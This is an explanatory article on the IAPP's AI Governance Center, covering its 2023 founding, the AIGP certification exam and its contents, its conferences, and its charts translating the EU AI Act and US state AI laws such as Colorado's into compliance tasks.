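# The Founding of the IAPP AI Governance Center, 2023

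## Why did a privacy association open an AI governance center in May 2023?

The AI Governance Center is a unit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the main professional body for people who oversee the handling of personal data in companies and public agencies. The IAPP opened the Center on 10 May 2023 to train and certify people in AI governance, the policies, roles, assessments and checks by which an organization controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. By then the association had worked on privacy for 23 years and had about 80,000 members. Its leaders believed that those members could take on AI governance as well, and that many employers had already begun to assign it to them.

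### The association before AI

The IAPP is a not-for-profit association based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. When it started in 2000, few organizations had a privacy officer and the association had about 100 members, according to McGrail in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the first chair of its board, had managed a department of 200 people at Fleet Bank before a human resources director suggested the job of privacy officer. Scanlan replied, "What's that?" The new office had three people, including Scanlan.

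In 2002 the board hired J. Trevor Hughes as executive director. Scanlan later told the IAPP that Hughes was "the best hire I ever had". Hughes, a Canadian, had been a privacy attorney at a technology company in Massachusetts and has also headed two industry groups, the Network Advertising Initiative and the Email Sender and Provider Coalition, according to the HR Policy Association's *J. Trevor Hughes*. When Hughes took over, the IAPP had 300 members, a volunteer board and no headquarters, he recalled in Business NH Magazine's *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing*.

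Much of the association's work is teaching courses and giving exams. It offers separate certifications in the privacy law of a particular region, managing a privacy program, and building privacy into technology. A privacy program is the staff, policies and procedures an organization maintains to handle personal data lawfully. The people who run one typically record what data the organization holds, write the rules for using it, train employees and check suppliers.

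They also carry out impact assessments, which are documented reviews, usually made before launch, of how a product or system could harm people and how to reduce the harm. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires one when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organization must describe what it intends to do with the data and why, judge whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out its safeguards. One case the law lists is automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Software that scores loan applicants can easily fit that description, so European privacy staff had to review some algorithms well before ChatGPT was released.

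### The GDPR as a precedent

The GDPR also created a job, the data protection officer. Public authorities must appoint one, except for courts acting in their judicial role. So must organizations whose core business involves regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records. The officer advises the organization on its duties and on impact assessments, monitors compliance, and deals with the regulator. The officer reports directly to top management, and the employer may not instruct the officer on how to do this work or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it.

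Organizations suddenly needed many data protection officers. In 2017 the IAPP had forecast at least 75,000 posts worldwide. A year after the GDPR took effect, Fennessy (2019), in *Study*, estimated that 500,000 organizations in Europe had registered an officer. Close to 200,000 of them were in Germany, which had required such officers before the GDPR. The estimate is not directly comparable with the forecast because one officer can serve several organizations. In France, almost 52,000 organizations shared just under 18,000 officers. If that ratio held everywhere, Europe alone would have had some 170,000 officers, more than twice the worldwide forecast.

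The IAPP grew along with the privacy profession. It had roughly 8,800 members in mid-2011 (Colati, 2019, *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 28 June 2019*), and passed 30,000 in 2017 and 50,000 in May 2019. The GDPR cannot explain all of this growth, because membership had already reached 20,000 in 2015, the year before the EU adopted the law. But the association gave the GDPR much of the credit. When it issued its 25,000th certification, Duball, in *IAPP hits 25k certifications globally*, named the GDPR and California's consumer privacy law as large contributors to the profession's growth. Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, thought the GDPR had also raised the profession's standing by getting privacy staff the attention of executives and boards.

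When the IAPP had 75,000 members, Hughes told Business NH Magazine that a national US privacy law would be "a massive catalyst for growth and change" and that the IAPP would train the people companies would then need. In making the case for the AI Governance Center, the IAPP likewise had good reason to think that new rules would create demand for trained staff, but it also stood to gain from saying so. In May 2023, however, the main law in prospect, the EU AI Act, was still a draft.

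### The spring of ChatGPT

About 5,000 people came to Washington on 4 and 5 April 2023 for the Global Privacy Summit, the IAPP's annual conference. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and on the first morning Canada's privacy commissioner announced an investigation of it. MLex's *AI sets the global privacy agenda* (2023) described privacy professionals going home with "a major new area of focus" and much to learn. Feuer (2023), who oversees a privacy certification program for video game and toy companies, timed how long it took for somebody to mention ChatGPT in hallway conversations and reported an average of just under three minutes in *IAPP or “AI”-PP?*.

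Some of this was fashion, but the Italian and Canadian actions gave privacy staff a practical reason to pay attention, because both came from privacy regulators. LaCasse (2023) reported in *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices* that the Italian authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its model, and alleged that it failed to check users' ages. Privacy offices already handled such questions. In a keynote speech, Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that existing American laws on deceptive business practices and on discrimination in jobs, lending and housing also applied to AI.

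The program included an all-day workshop on AI governance run by an IAPP researcher. Rocco Panetta, the association's country leader for Italy, proposed that companies using AI combine the roles of data protection officer and chief ethics officer. Panelists elsewhere recommended written principles, teams drawn from several departments, an inventory of models and data, closer checks on vendors, staff training and risk assessment. Feuer thought the list sounded much like instructions for building a privacy program.

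A panel at the IAPP's 2019 conference for Australia and New Zealand had already discussed using privacy impact assessments to manage AI risks, as Moens and Selby (2023) recalled in *GPS 2023*. By 2023, more companies had to manage those risks. JD Supra's *Things We Learned at the 2023 IAPP* (2023) reported that organizations were scrambling to deploy generative AI and were asking chief privacy officers to lead its governance.

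At the Summit, Andrea Jelinek, then head of the board that coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, thought that organizations needed teams with technologists, managers and lawyers who could find a common language, as well as privacy specialists (Roccia, 2023, *A view from Brussels*).

### The launch and the argument for it

The Center opened five weeks later. In a letter to members, the IAPP announced that its board had unanimously approved the project. The letter does not date the vote, but the IAPP had probably been planning the Center since before the Summit, since it named 17 advisers and a conference city on launch day. The IAPP (2023) promised a weekly newsletter, an annual conference beginning in Boston that November, and a new training course and certification. The Center would be part of the association and serve both privacy staff and the growing number of people whose main job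 was AI governance.

Hughes argued that organizations were short of the tools and people needed to put AI principles into effect. Governments, companies and research groups had by then published many sets of principles, and the US standards agency NIST had a framework for managing AI risk. "What there's less of right now is tools and structures inside organizations" to apply them, Hughes said in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023). In Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance*, Hughes said that an AI bill of rights, risk frameworks and research centers were all essential, but "none of it means anything if there aren't people inside organizations" to do the work.

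The claim that AI governance needs staff is hard to dispute. A principle of fairness may change nothing at a company unless somebody has the time and authority to examine a hiring tool before managers start using it. It is more debatable whether privacy professionals should do this work, since lawyers, security teams, risk managers and data scientists could also have claimed it. The IAPP based its case on its members' skills and on its own survey with the consultancy FTI, in which more than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy program.

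Hughes claimed that privacy staff had the skills to handle emerging risks, understand new technology and apply the rules of many jurisdictions at once. Their work overlapped most clearly with AI governance in impact assessments. Bloomberg Law explained that privacy staff already used these to work out how a product launch would affect the personal data a company held, and that a similar assessment could examine how an AI system would affect its users or society, such as whether automated lending decisions would perpetuate discrimination.

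Hughes also conceded that, although privacy staff had "massively transferable skills", AI raised issues that had not traditionally been theirs: algorithmic bias, fairness, testing for discriminatory outcomes, content moderation and intellectual property. For example, a lender may collect its data lawfully, store it securely and tell customers exactly how it uses it, but its model may still turn down qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. Somebody has to compare results across groups to find this out and decide which differences are unacceptable, and a review of how the lender handles data need not include such a test. Intellectual property law may also bar a developer from copying a novel or a photograph that contains no personal data.

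The public statements on launch day were more confident than Hughes's view that privacy professionals had a head start and a good deal to learn. In the press release, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, called them "ideally suited to this challenge." Hughes's view is easier to defend, and it also gives people a reason to take a course.

### The advisory board

Montgomery was one of the Center's advisers. The press release lists 18 names for 17 people because it names Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells twice. The letter to members has the correct list, which breaks down as follows.

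| Type of adviser | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate privacy chiefs | 5 | Julie Brill (Microsoft), Keith Enright (Google), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Anna Zeiter (eBay), Alisa Bergman (Fanatics) |
| Corporate compliance chief | 1 | Simon McDougall (ZoomInfo) |
| Law firm partners | 3 | Brenda Leong (BNH.AI), Dominique Shelton Leipzig (Mayer Brown), Eduardo Ustaran (Hogan Lovells) |
| Academics | 3 | Dennis Hirsch (Ohio State), Brent Mittelstadt (Oxford), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown) |
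| Government officials | 2 | Naomi Lefkovitz (NIST), Denise Wong (Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority) |
| Others | 3 | Seth Dobrin (Responsible AI Institute), Cornelia Kutterer (technology policy expert), Frith Tweedie (Simply Privacy) |

Their task was to comment on the training and certification as the IAPP developed them, and to put the association in touch with people it should consult. Hughes told Tech Brew that the IAPP would "stay in our lane" while making AI governance a profession as quickly and as well as it could.

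More than half of the advisers came from law firms or companies' privacy and compliance offices, which fits a plan to retrain privacy staff. But the board left out some people with a stake in the result. Judging by the job titles, no adviser ran a team that built AI systems, and no consumer group or trade union had a seat. The privacy chiefs of Microsoft and Google were advisers while their companies were releasing the Bing and Bard chatbots, which Bloomberg Law gave as examples of the rapid deployment behind the initiative. Such advisers knew the problem firsthand, but their employers also had an interest in how demanding the profession's standards would be.

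### A director from outside privacy

The Center had no managing director for its first five months. On 12 October 2023 the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan, whose career had been in government data and AI policy, to the post. Casovan was to speak publicly for the association on AI governance, set the Center's direction, contribute to its content, and deal with industry, regulators and international organizations.

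Casovan grew up in Alberta and worked on digital government for the city of Edmonton before moving to the Canadian federal government. As director of data and digital there, Casovan led the development of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs the government's own use of AI systems. The IAPP describes it as the first national government policy for responsible AI. Casovan concluded from this work that people must help oversee such systems, according to Swift (2024), in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*. Casovan then became executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that develops certifications for AI systems. Dobrin, the institute's president, already sat on the Center's advisory board.

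In the IAPP's *Ashley Casovan wants you to govern your AI responsibly*, Casovan maintained that the Canadian directive was still sound but acknowledged that its drafters had not had systems like ChatGPT in mind. In Casovan's view, generative AI brought different harms that needed different remedies. Casovan also disliked talk of AI as a single thing, because systems that work differently need different oversight. Casovan had a wider group in mind than the launch publicity did, and said that what the IAPP had done for privacy professionals could serve "many other individuals" who wanted to learn about AI.

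In late November 2026, the IAPP still listed Hughes as president and chief executive, and two of the original advisers were now on its board, Montgomery as vice chair and McDougall as a director. Casovan was still the Center's managing director on 2 December, when *Notes from the AI Governance Center* carried a column signed with that title. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both published essays that week on keeping AI under human control. Casovan replied that the decisions did not belong to the frontier laboratories alone, because the people who buy, use and govern AI systems also shape what becomes of them.

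## How did the Center train and certify people?

The Center's main offering to individuals is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), a training course and certification. The IAPP published an outline of the subject in June 2023, launched online training that October, and gave the first exam in April 2024, eleven months after opening the Center. Meanwhile, it recruited companies to train their staff and started an annual conference.

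### The first body of knowledge

The outline, which the IAPP calls a body of knowledge, lists what the exam tests. Later versions also give the number of questions on each part. Doug Forman, the association's certification director, told the IAPP that it had put together the first version "much more quickly than we normally would" because so many people had volunteered to help. The contributors came from law, ethics, academia and computer science as well as privacy, and IBM employees commented on drafts.

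Brenda Leong, one of the Center's advisers, became executive editor of the curriculum. Leong observed that employers were already asking privacy staff to lead on AI, and thought those staff were "as well positioned as anyone" to do so. This was a more modest claim than Montgomery's "ideally suited" at the launch. Leong reasoned that the risks of AI models have enough in common with privacy risks to make privacy a good starting point.

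The exam began with seven domains, judging by the IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024), which advises candidates to be proficient in "the seven domains." The IAPP's news report on the release of the first version gave the number of parts as six, but the handbook is the better authority because it sets the official rules for the exam and took effect two days before the first sitting. The report's count was either a mistake or based on an earlier arrangement.

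### Online training and the foundational supporters

The online course opened on 2 October 2023. On the same day, the IAPP named 45 organizations as foundational supporters of the Center. Together they committed to training more than 1,000 of their employees in AI governance, according to the IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023). Hughes justified the effort with IAPP research, which found that 60% of organizations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, but only 20% had a designated AI governance professional.

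The supporters included Google, IBM, Microsoft, Pfizer, Vodafone, Walgreens and seven law firms. Some sold products that employers and lenders use to make decisions about people, such as FICO's credit scores and the recruitment software of Workday and iCIMS. Others, including Credo AI and TechGDPR, sold compliance software or advice and could use the credential to win clients. The press release described the supporters as ranging from Fortune 500 companies to "global government agencies", but the published list includes no government agency.

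The pledge averaged about 22 employees per organization, a small number for organizations of this size, and the announcement set no deadline for training them. It did give the IAPP early customers, including some well-known names it could cite to others. Google, IBM, Microsoft and ZoomInfo also had executives on the Center's advisory board, so they were advising on the course, endorsing it and sending employees to take it.

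### The first exam

The IAPP announced the exam on 5 March 2024, when nobody yet held the certificate. By then more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, Hughes said in the IAPP (2024) announcement.

Swift reported that about 200 people took the exam in Washington on 4 April, during that year's Global Privacy Summit. They waited until late April for their results, whereas later candidates would get theirs as soon as they finished. The delay probably gave the exam board time to set the pass mark. The board decides how many correct answers a candidate needs to pass, and the IAPP converts that number to 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. A score of 300 therefore does not mean that a candidate answered 60% of the questions correctly.

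The IAPP requires no degree, work experience or earlier certificate to take the exam. The handbook recommends it to people in AI compliance, risk management, law, data science, AI project management, model operations, social science and "trust". Privacy professionals are not on the list, although the IAPP had founded the Center on the premise that they were suited to the work. The handbook describes responsible AI as "largely a discrete domain of knowledge" that requires its own continuing education, so the IAPP evidently did not consider a privacy certificate sufficient preparation.

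The exam covers so many occupations that it has to concentrate on what they have in common. The IAPP first set out their roles separately in September 2026, when it published Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*.

### What the exam covers now

The version of the AIGP exam in force since 2 February 2026 has four domains and 100 questions, 85 of them scored. Testing bodies often use unscored questions to try out new material. The table gives the ranges from the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). The changes the IAPP announced for 2026 did not include new totals for the domains.

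| Domain | Main subjects | Scored questions | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | Types of AI, risks, roles, company policies | 16–20 | 19–24% |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | Privacy law, other existing law, AI-specific law, industry standards | 19–23 | 22–27% |
| III. Governing AI development | Design, training data, testing, release, monitoring | 21–25 | 25–29% |
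| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | Choosing a system, vendor terms, assessment, monitoring | 21–25 | 25–29% |

The midpoints of the four ranges add up to exactly 85, so the ranges evidently cover only scored questions. AI-specific law, one of four topics in the second domain, now gets 6 to 8 of these questions, or 7.1% to 9.4% of the score. A candidate who knew nothing about the EU AI Act or any similar law would therefore lose less than a tenth of the marks. Development and deployment together account for 42 to 50 questions, or 49% to 59% of the score.

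The exam therefore describes a job that involves more process management than statutory interpretation. In the development domain, the AI governance professional defines a model's purpose, reviews its impact assessment, documents the organization's right to use the training data, and checks that the model is ready for release. After release, the professional monitors the model and works with other departments to find out why problems occurred. In the deployment domain, the professional looks for risks in a vendor's contract, arranges user training, watches for unintended uses, and has a way to switch the system off.

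Some of this is familiar privacy work, such as the impact assessments in both domains. But privacy law had only 4 to 6 questions in the 2025 blueprint, or 5% to 7% of the score. Privacy professionals who take the exam will find their working habits more useful than their knowledge of the GDPR, but they still have to learn how teams test a model for bias or notice that its performance is getting worse.

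The exam went from seven domains to four in February 2025. In the second version, the IAPP wanted to separate development more clearly from deployment and to focus on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions". The IAPP still promises knowledge of "debated issues surrounding AI governance" on its certification page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, though that subject no longer has its own domain. As companies began to put AI governance into practice, the IAPP shifted the exam from a survey of the field to the tasks of a particular job.

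The February 2026 revision moved slightly in the other direction. The 2025 version had 5 to 7 questions on the EU AI Act and left out individual US state AI laws because, the IAPP explained, they were piecemeal and could overwhelm the rest of the exam. The 2026 version widened the topic to include other AI laws that legislatures had passed and raised the range to 6 to 8 questions. It also added the word "system" in many places where the outline had mentioned only models, which matters because a deployer usually has to oversee a whole product, not just the model inside it.

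Forman had expected a review every six months, but the IAPP now reviews the body of knowledge once a year and gives candidates at least 90 days' notice of new content. The exam has several versions, and the IAPP typically updates about 10% to 15% of each one a year, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. This keeps the test stable and fair to people who have already begun studying. But a new kind of AI system may be in wide use for a year or more before it affects many of the questions.

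### What a pass demonstrates

All the questions are multiple choice, so candidates do not write code or essays, test a model or carry out an assessment. In the 2024 exam, about 30% of the questions were tied to case studies. Candidates have two and three-quarter hours, or 99 seconds per question. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. One of its sample questions is about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. In another, candidates choose which three of five measurements are worth tracking once a model is in use.

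The IAPP grades the difficulty of its questions with Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills in six levels, in order remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. Most IAPP questions are at the first four levels, so the exam can show that a candidate knows what a bias test is for and recognizes when a company needs one. It is weaker evidence that the candidate could judge the test's results and defend that judgment to managers who want to launch the product, because the taxonomy places justifying a decision at the fifth level.

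The certificate still has some value. An employer hiring for a new role has reason to want some assurance that applicants share a vocabulary and know the main steps, and Casovan argued in 2024 that certification would establish "a common level of competencies". But the handbook goes further and describes the exam as a measure of professional competence and experience. Because the exam requires no experience and includes no practical task, passing it is better evidence of knowledge than of competence or experience.

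Certificate holders must earn 20 credits of continuing education every two years. They can get up to 12 from a single IAPP event or from an AI event run by someone else. Up to seven can come from their own work, such as drafting an AI policy, auditing a system or taking part in a red-teaming exercise, which deliberately tries to make a system fail. The rules therefore recognize some practical experience, but only after a person has passed.

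### From a separate conference to a shared one

The first AI Governance Global conference took place at a hotel in Boston's Seaport district from 31 October to 3 November 2023, according to The Boston Calendar. Marathe (2023) reported in *In Case You Missed It* that the conference filled up at 1,200 attendees, many of them lawyers, technologists and government technology policy advisers. That was about a quarter of the attendance at the Global Privacy Summit in April, but a large turnout for a new event in a field where few people yet had a formal job.

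Panels discussed how the GDPR would accommodate AI and how to interpret President Biden's days-old executive order on AI. They also covered algorithmic disgorgement, a penalty by which the US Federal Trade Commission makes a company give up a model and the data behind it. In *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference*, Castic and Ruehr thought that regulators might use it more often against companies that develop models unlawfully. Castic and Ruehr also heard much discussion of NIST's risk management framework, and advised companies to adapt such a framework to their own business. They noted that regulators had not agreed on how to assess AI risks.

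Academics and advocates were also on the program. *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 1/2* (2023) reports that a research chair on AI regulation proposed two panels and the organizers accepted both. On the last afternoon, speakers from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the National Fair Housing Alliance joined two of the Center's academic advisers for an hour-long session called "What We're Missing". According to the CDT's *IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* (2023), the panel would explain how advocates had helped to define AI's harms and propose remedies. The session was a useful addition because the advisory board had no consumer group, but it gave advocates much less influence than a say in the curriculum would have.

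AI Governance Global was still a separate event when it returned to Boston in September 2025. In October 2026 the IAPP combined it in Seattle with Privacy. Security. Risk., its autumn conference on privacy and technology. The IAPP plans to combine the two again in Vancouver in September 2027, and its events list also uses the AI Governance Global name for a data protection conference in London in April 2027. The IAPP has also dropped "Privacy" from the name of its main spring event, which is now the Global Summit, with the subtitle "Privacy | AI governance | Cybersecurity law".

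Casovan welcomed the change. At the 2026 Summit, AI governance "no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference", and practical sessions had replaced introductory talks on the EU AI Act. One panel covered events that should prompt a company to review an AI system again, such as a new data source, a change in what the system does or a new law. Participants also discussed using AI agents for some governance work. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *6 Key Takeaways From the IAPP 2026 Global Summit* (2026) similarly found that the program treated AI as dependent on privacy and cybersecurity fundamentals rather than as a standalone topic.

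A combined conference is probably more convenient for privacy staff with AI duties. It may be less attractive to the other group the Center set out to serve, people who work mainly on AI governance and may have no background in privacy. The merger may mean that AI governance has become central to the IAPP, that the IAPP would rather not run another conference, or both.

### Holders, fees and rivals

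The IAPP does not publish a separate count of AIGP holders. It reports more than 90,000 members and 100,000 certifications awarded across all its programs, but neither number can be used as a count of AIGP holders. The certification total includes the much older privacy certificates, and one person can hold several.

The exam cost $649 for members and $799 for others in 2024, and Open Exam Prep's *200+ Free AIGP Practice Questions*, a test preparation page, listed the same prices in 2026. Under the 2024 rules, a second attempt cost $475 for members and $625 for others. Membership is $295 a year, which is more than the $150 it saves on the exam. Nonmembers pay $250 every two years to keep the certificate, although the 2024 rules waived this fee for the first term. The official textbook, the IAPP's *AI Governance*, costs $95.

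The closest competitor is ISACA, an association of more than 195,000 members who work mainly in IT audit, security and risk. It has created a separate AI credential for each of these fields.

| Credential | Year introduced | Intended for | Entry requirement at launch, besides the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | 2024 | People in any profession who govern AI | None |
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | 2025 | Experienced auditors | An established audit or accounting certificate |
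| Advanced in AI Security Management (ISACA) | 2025 | Security managers | One of two established security certificates |
| Advanced in AI Risk (ISACA) | 2026 | IT risk professionals | Relevant experience and one of 25 certificates |

ISACA's *AAIA allows experienced auditors to demonstrate their knowledge on AI governance* introduced the audit credential, which covers how to audit AI systems and how to use AI in an audit. ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* describes the risk credential as a way to refine expertise that candidates already have. The IAPP offers a general qualification that a newcomer can earn, while ISACA has so far added AI to professions with their own standards and exams. An employer that wants someone to audit a model has reason to prefer ISACA's approach. The AIGP better suits a coordinator who has to bring lawyers, engineers and buyers together.

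That division may not last. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA plans to launch an AI governance certification in early 2027 and was accepting applications for a trial version in October 2026. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it as an umbrella over the work of security, audit and risk staff, which is close to the role the IAPP had claimed for the AIGP. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity association ISC2 expects to introduce its first AI security certification at about the same time and was looking for 3,000 volunteers to try out the exam.

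## How did the Center turn the EU AI Act and US state laws into tasks for compliance staff?

AI-specific law is only a small part of the AIGP exam, so compliance staff need other help to learn what the law requires of their employer. The IAPP provides much of that help in charts. Its legislative trackers cover laws and bills in many countries or US states, and other charts break down the EU AI Act by the kind of organization that has to comply.

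### The global tracker

When the Center opened, there was little AI law to track. The EU AI Act was still a proposal, and American states had mostly begun by restricting their own agencies' use of AI or setting up task forces to study it. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites an estimate of 86 state bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and a count of 589 in 2025 from the same source.

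The 25 August 2023 edition of the IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker* covered 15 jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, India, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Its four columns listed each jurisdiction's AI-specific law and policy, the relevant authorities, other laws that might apply, and the wider context, such as the country's place in a ranking of AI investment and innovation. Nine entries, including those for Japan, India and Singapore, began with a statement that the jurisdiction had no AI-specific law or no comprehensive one.

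The EU entry described the Act as having reached the trilogue, where the Commission, Council and Parliament negotiate a final text. It listed measures under discussion, such as bans on manipulative systems, duties for providers of high-risk systems, and a public database. The IAPP expected the Act to pass by the end of 2023 or early in 2024, which was close, since it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

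Compliance officers could do little with a list of proposals except prepare for them, but the tracker's column on authorities was more immediately useful. It named eight national data protection authorities alongside the planned AI Board, so privacy staff could see that regulators they already dealt with would likely help enforce AI law. The IAPP warned that the tracker was "not globally comprehensive" and left out some initiatives even in the places it covered.

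The tracker now has a map and a directory as well as the chart, and only IAPP members can use it. Commenting on the February 2026 update in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Simpson called the EU AI Act a high-water mark and said governments had since tended to soften their rules in the name of competition and innovation. By then, South Korea and Japan, which had no AI law in the 2023 edition, had each passed one. South Korea's law includes transparency and safety requirements. Japan's is lighter and relies on cooperation, but the government can publicly name companies that use AI to violate human rights.

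### Sorting the state laws

In May 2024, Colorado enacted the first major American law on commercial AI that applies across many industries. On 23 May, the IAPP published the first version of its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), which covers bills that apply to private companies in more than one sector.

The edition of 3 March 2026, the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), classifies each law or bill in two ways. A letter gives the type of system: A for AI systems in general, F for foundation or frontier models, D for automated decision-making and G for generative AI. Twelve columns then cover the kinds of obligation:

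- governance programs and documentation, assessments, staff training, and a designated responsible person;
- general public notices, labels or notification, explanations or incident reports, and documentation that developers supply to their customers;
- registration, third-party review, a right to opt out or appeal, and nondiscrimination.

A number in a column shows who has the duty: 1 for deployers, 2 for developers and 3 for distributors, a group that includes importers and integrators. A company can skip the bills on systems it does not use, then read across the remaining rows for duties that match its role. The chart had 55 entries for active bills in 22 states, some of them pairs of companion bills, and eight signed laws in five states.

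| State | Signed law | Systems covered | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 2013 | Generative AI | Developers |
| California | SB 942 | Generative AI | Developers |
| California | SB 53 | Frontier models | Developers |
| Colorado | SB 205 | Automated decisions | Deployers and developers |
| New York | AB 6453B (the RAISE Act) | Frontier models | Developers |
| Texas | HB 149 | AI systems in general | Deployers, developers and distributors |
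| Utah | SB 149 | Generative AI | Deployers and developers |
| Utah | SB 226 | Generative AI | Deployers |

Half of the signed laws put duties only on developers. Colorado's row was by far the most important for a company that buys its AI from others, because it held seven of the eleven deployer entries among the signed laws.

### Hiring software under the EU AI Act

The IAPP's separate chart for Europe, *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix* by its researcher Fazlioglu, sorts the Act's articles by three classes of technology (high-risk systems, AI systems, and general-purpose models) and by six kinds of operator, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants, for example, therefore has to establish which class of technology it has bought and which kind of operator it is.

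The software is high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. As the provider, the vendor has the heavier duties. The IAPP's *EU AI Act* (2024) chart sets out these duties, which include managing risk, controlling data quality, documenting the system, designing it for human oversight, and demonstrating compliance through a conformity assessment.

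Under Article 26 of the Act, the employer, as the deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and stop using the system and alert the vendor if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. The employer must tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Before using one in the workplace, it must also tell the affected workers and their representatives.

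Some guides, including one from the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, also link hiring tools to the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Most private employers do not have to complete one for hiring, because Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. A city government that bought the same tools would have to complete one, but it could reuse relevant parts of its GDPR data protection impact assessment. Hullen points out in the IAPP article *Leveraging GDPR compliance* that the AI Act refers to the GDPR more than 30 times.

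If the employer set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the employer documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A compliance officer therefore needs to check how managers use the AI they already have, as well as what they plan to buy.

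None of the duties for high-risk hiring systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The lawmakers attributed the delays to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment.

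The rules will not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy ranking software in 2026 and keep using it after 2027 without taking on the deployer's duties, as long as the design stayed much the same. The GDPR would still apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

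The Omnibus also weakened the Act's AI literacy rule, which directly affects the Center's business. Since February 2025, the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have the easier task of taking measures to support its development. Employers can still pay for AIGP training, but they have less reason to think the law requires anything so thorough.

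Other parts of the Act are still in force. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and new bans on systems that produce nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The National Law Review warned organizations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The IAPP added the Omnibus to the introduction of its *EU AI Act* page. Members can also use an EU AI Act Regulatory Directory, listed among the IAPP's *Resources*.

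### The same software in Colorado

Colorado's row in the March 2026 chart has eight entries, which match the main duties of the 2024 act. The columns for training, a responsible person, registration and third-party review are empty. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the act as a broad governance framework. The act would have required deployers of certain high-risk systems to run risk-management programs, assess the systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

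Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. The US Justice Department intervened in the case (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). On 27 April a judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

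The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision about a person, including by ranking. It protects job applicants who live in Colorado. The table compares the chart's entries for the old act with what the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require when an employer uses ranking software.

| Column in the IAPP chart | Who had the duty under the 2024 act | What the new law requires |
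|---|---|---|
| Program and documentation | Deployers and developers | Records that show compliance, kept for three years; no risk-management program |
| Assessments | Deployers and developers | None |
| General notice | Deployers and developers | No separate public statement about governance |
| Labeling or notification | Deployers | Employer gives notice before using the software; a prominent posting near the application form is enough |
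| Explanation or incident reporting | Deployers and developers | Employer explains a rejection, and the software's part in it, within 30 days |
| Developer documentation | Developers | Vendor describes intended uses, training data, known limits and how to review results |
| Opt out or appeal | Deployers | Employer offers correction of wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
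| Nondiscrimination | Deployers and developers | No new duty of care; existing discrimination law still applies |

The employer no longer has to check the tool for discrimination before using it, but it has to be ready to answer individual applicants. The law firm Proskauer advised employers to start by identifying which of their tools the law might cover and what notices, records and review processes they would need.

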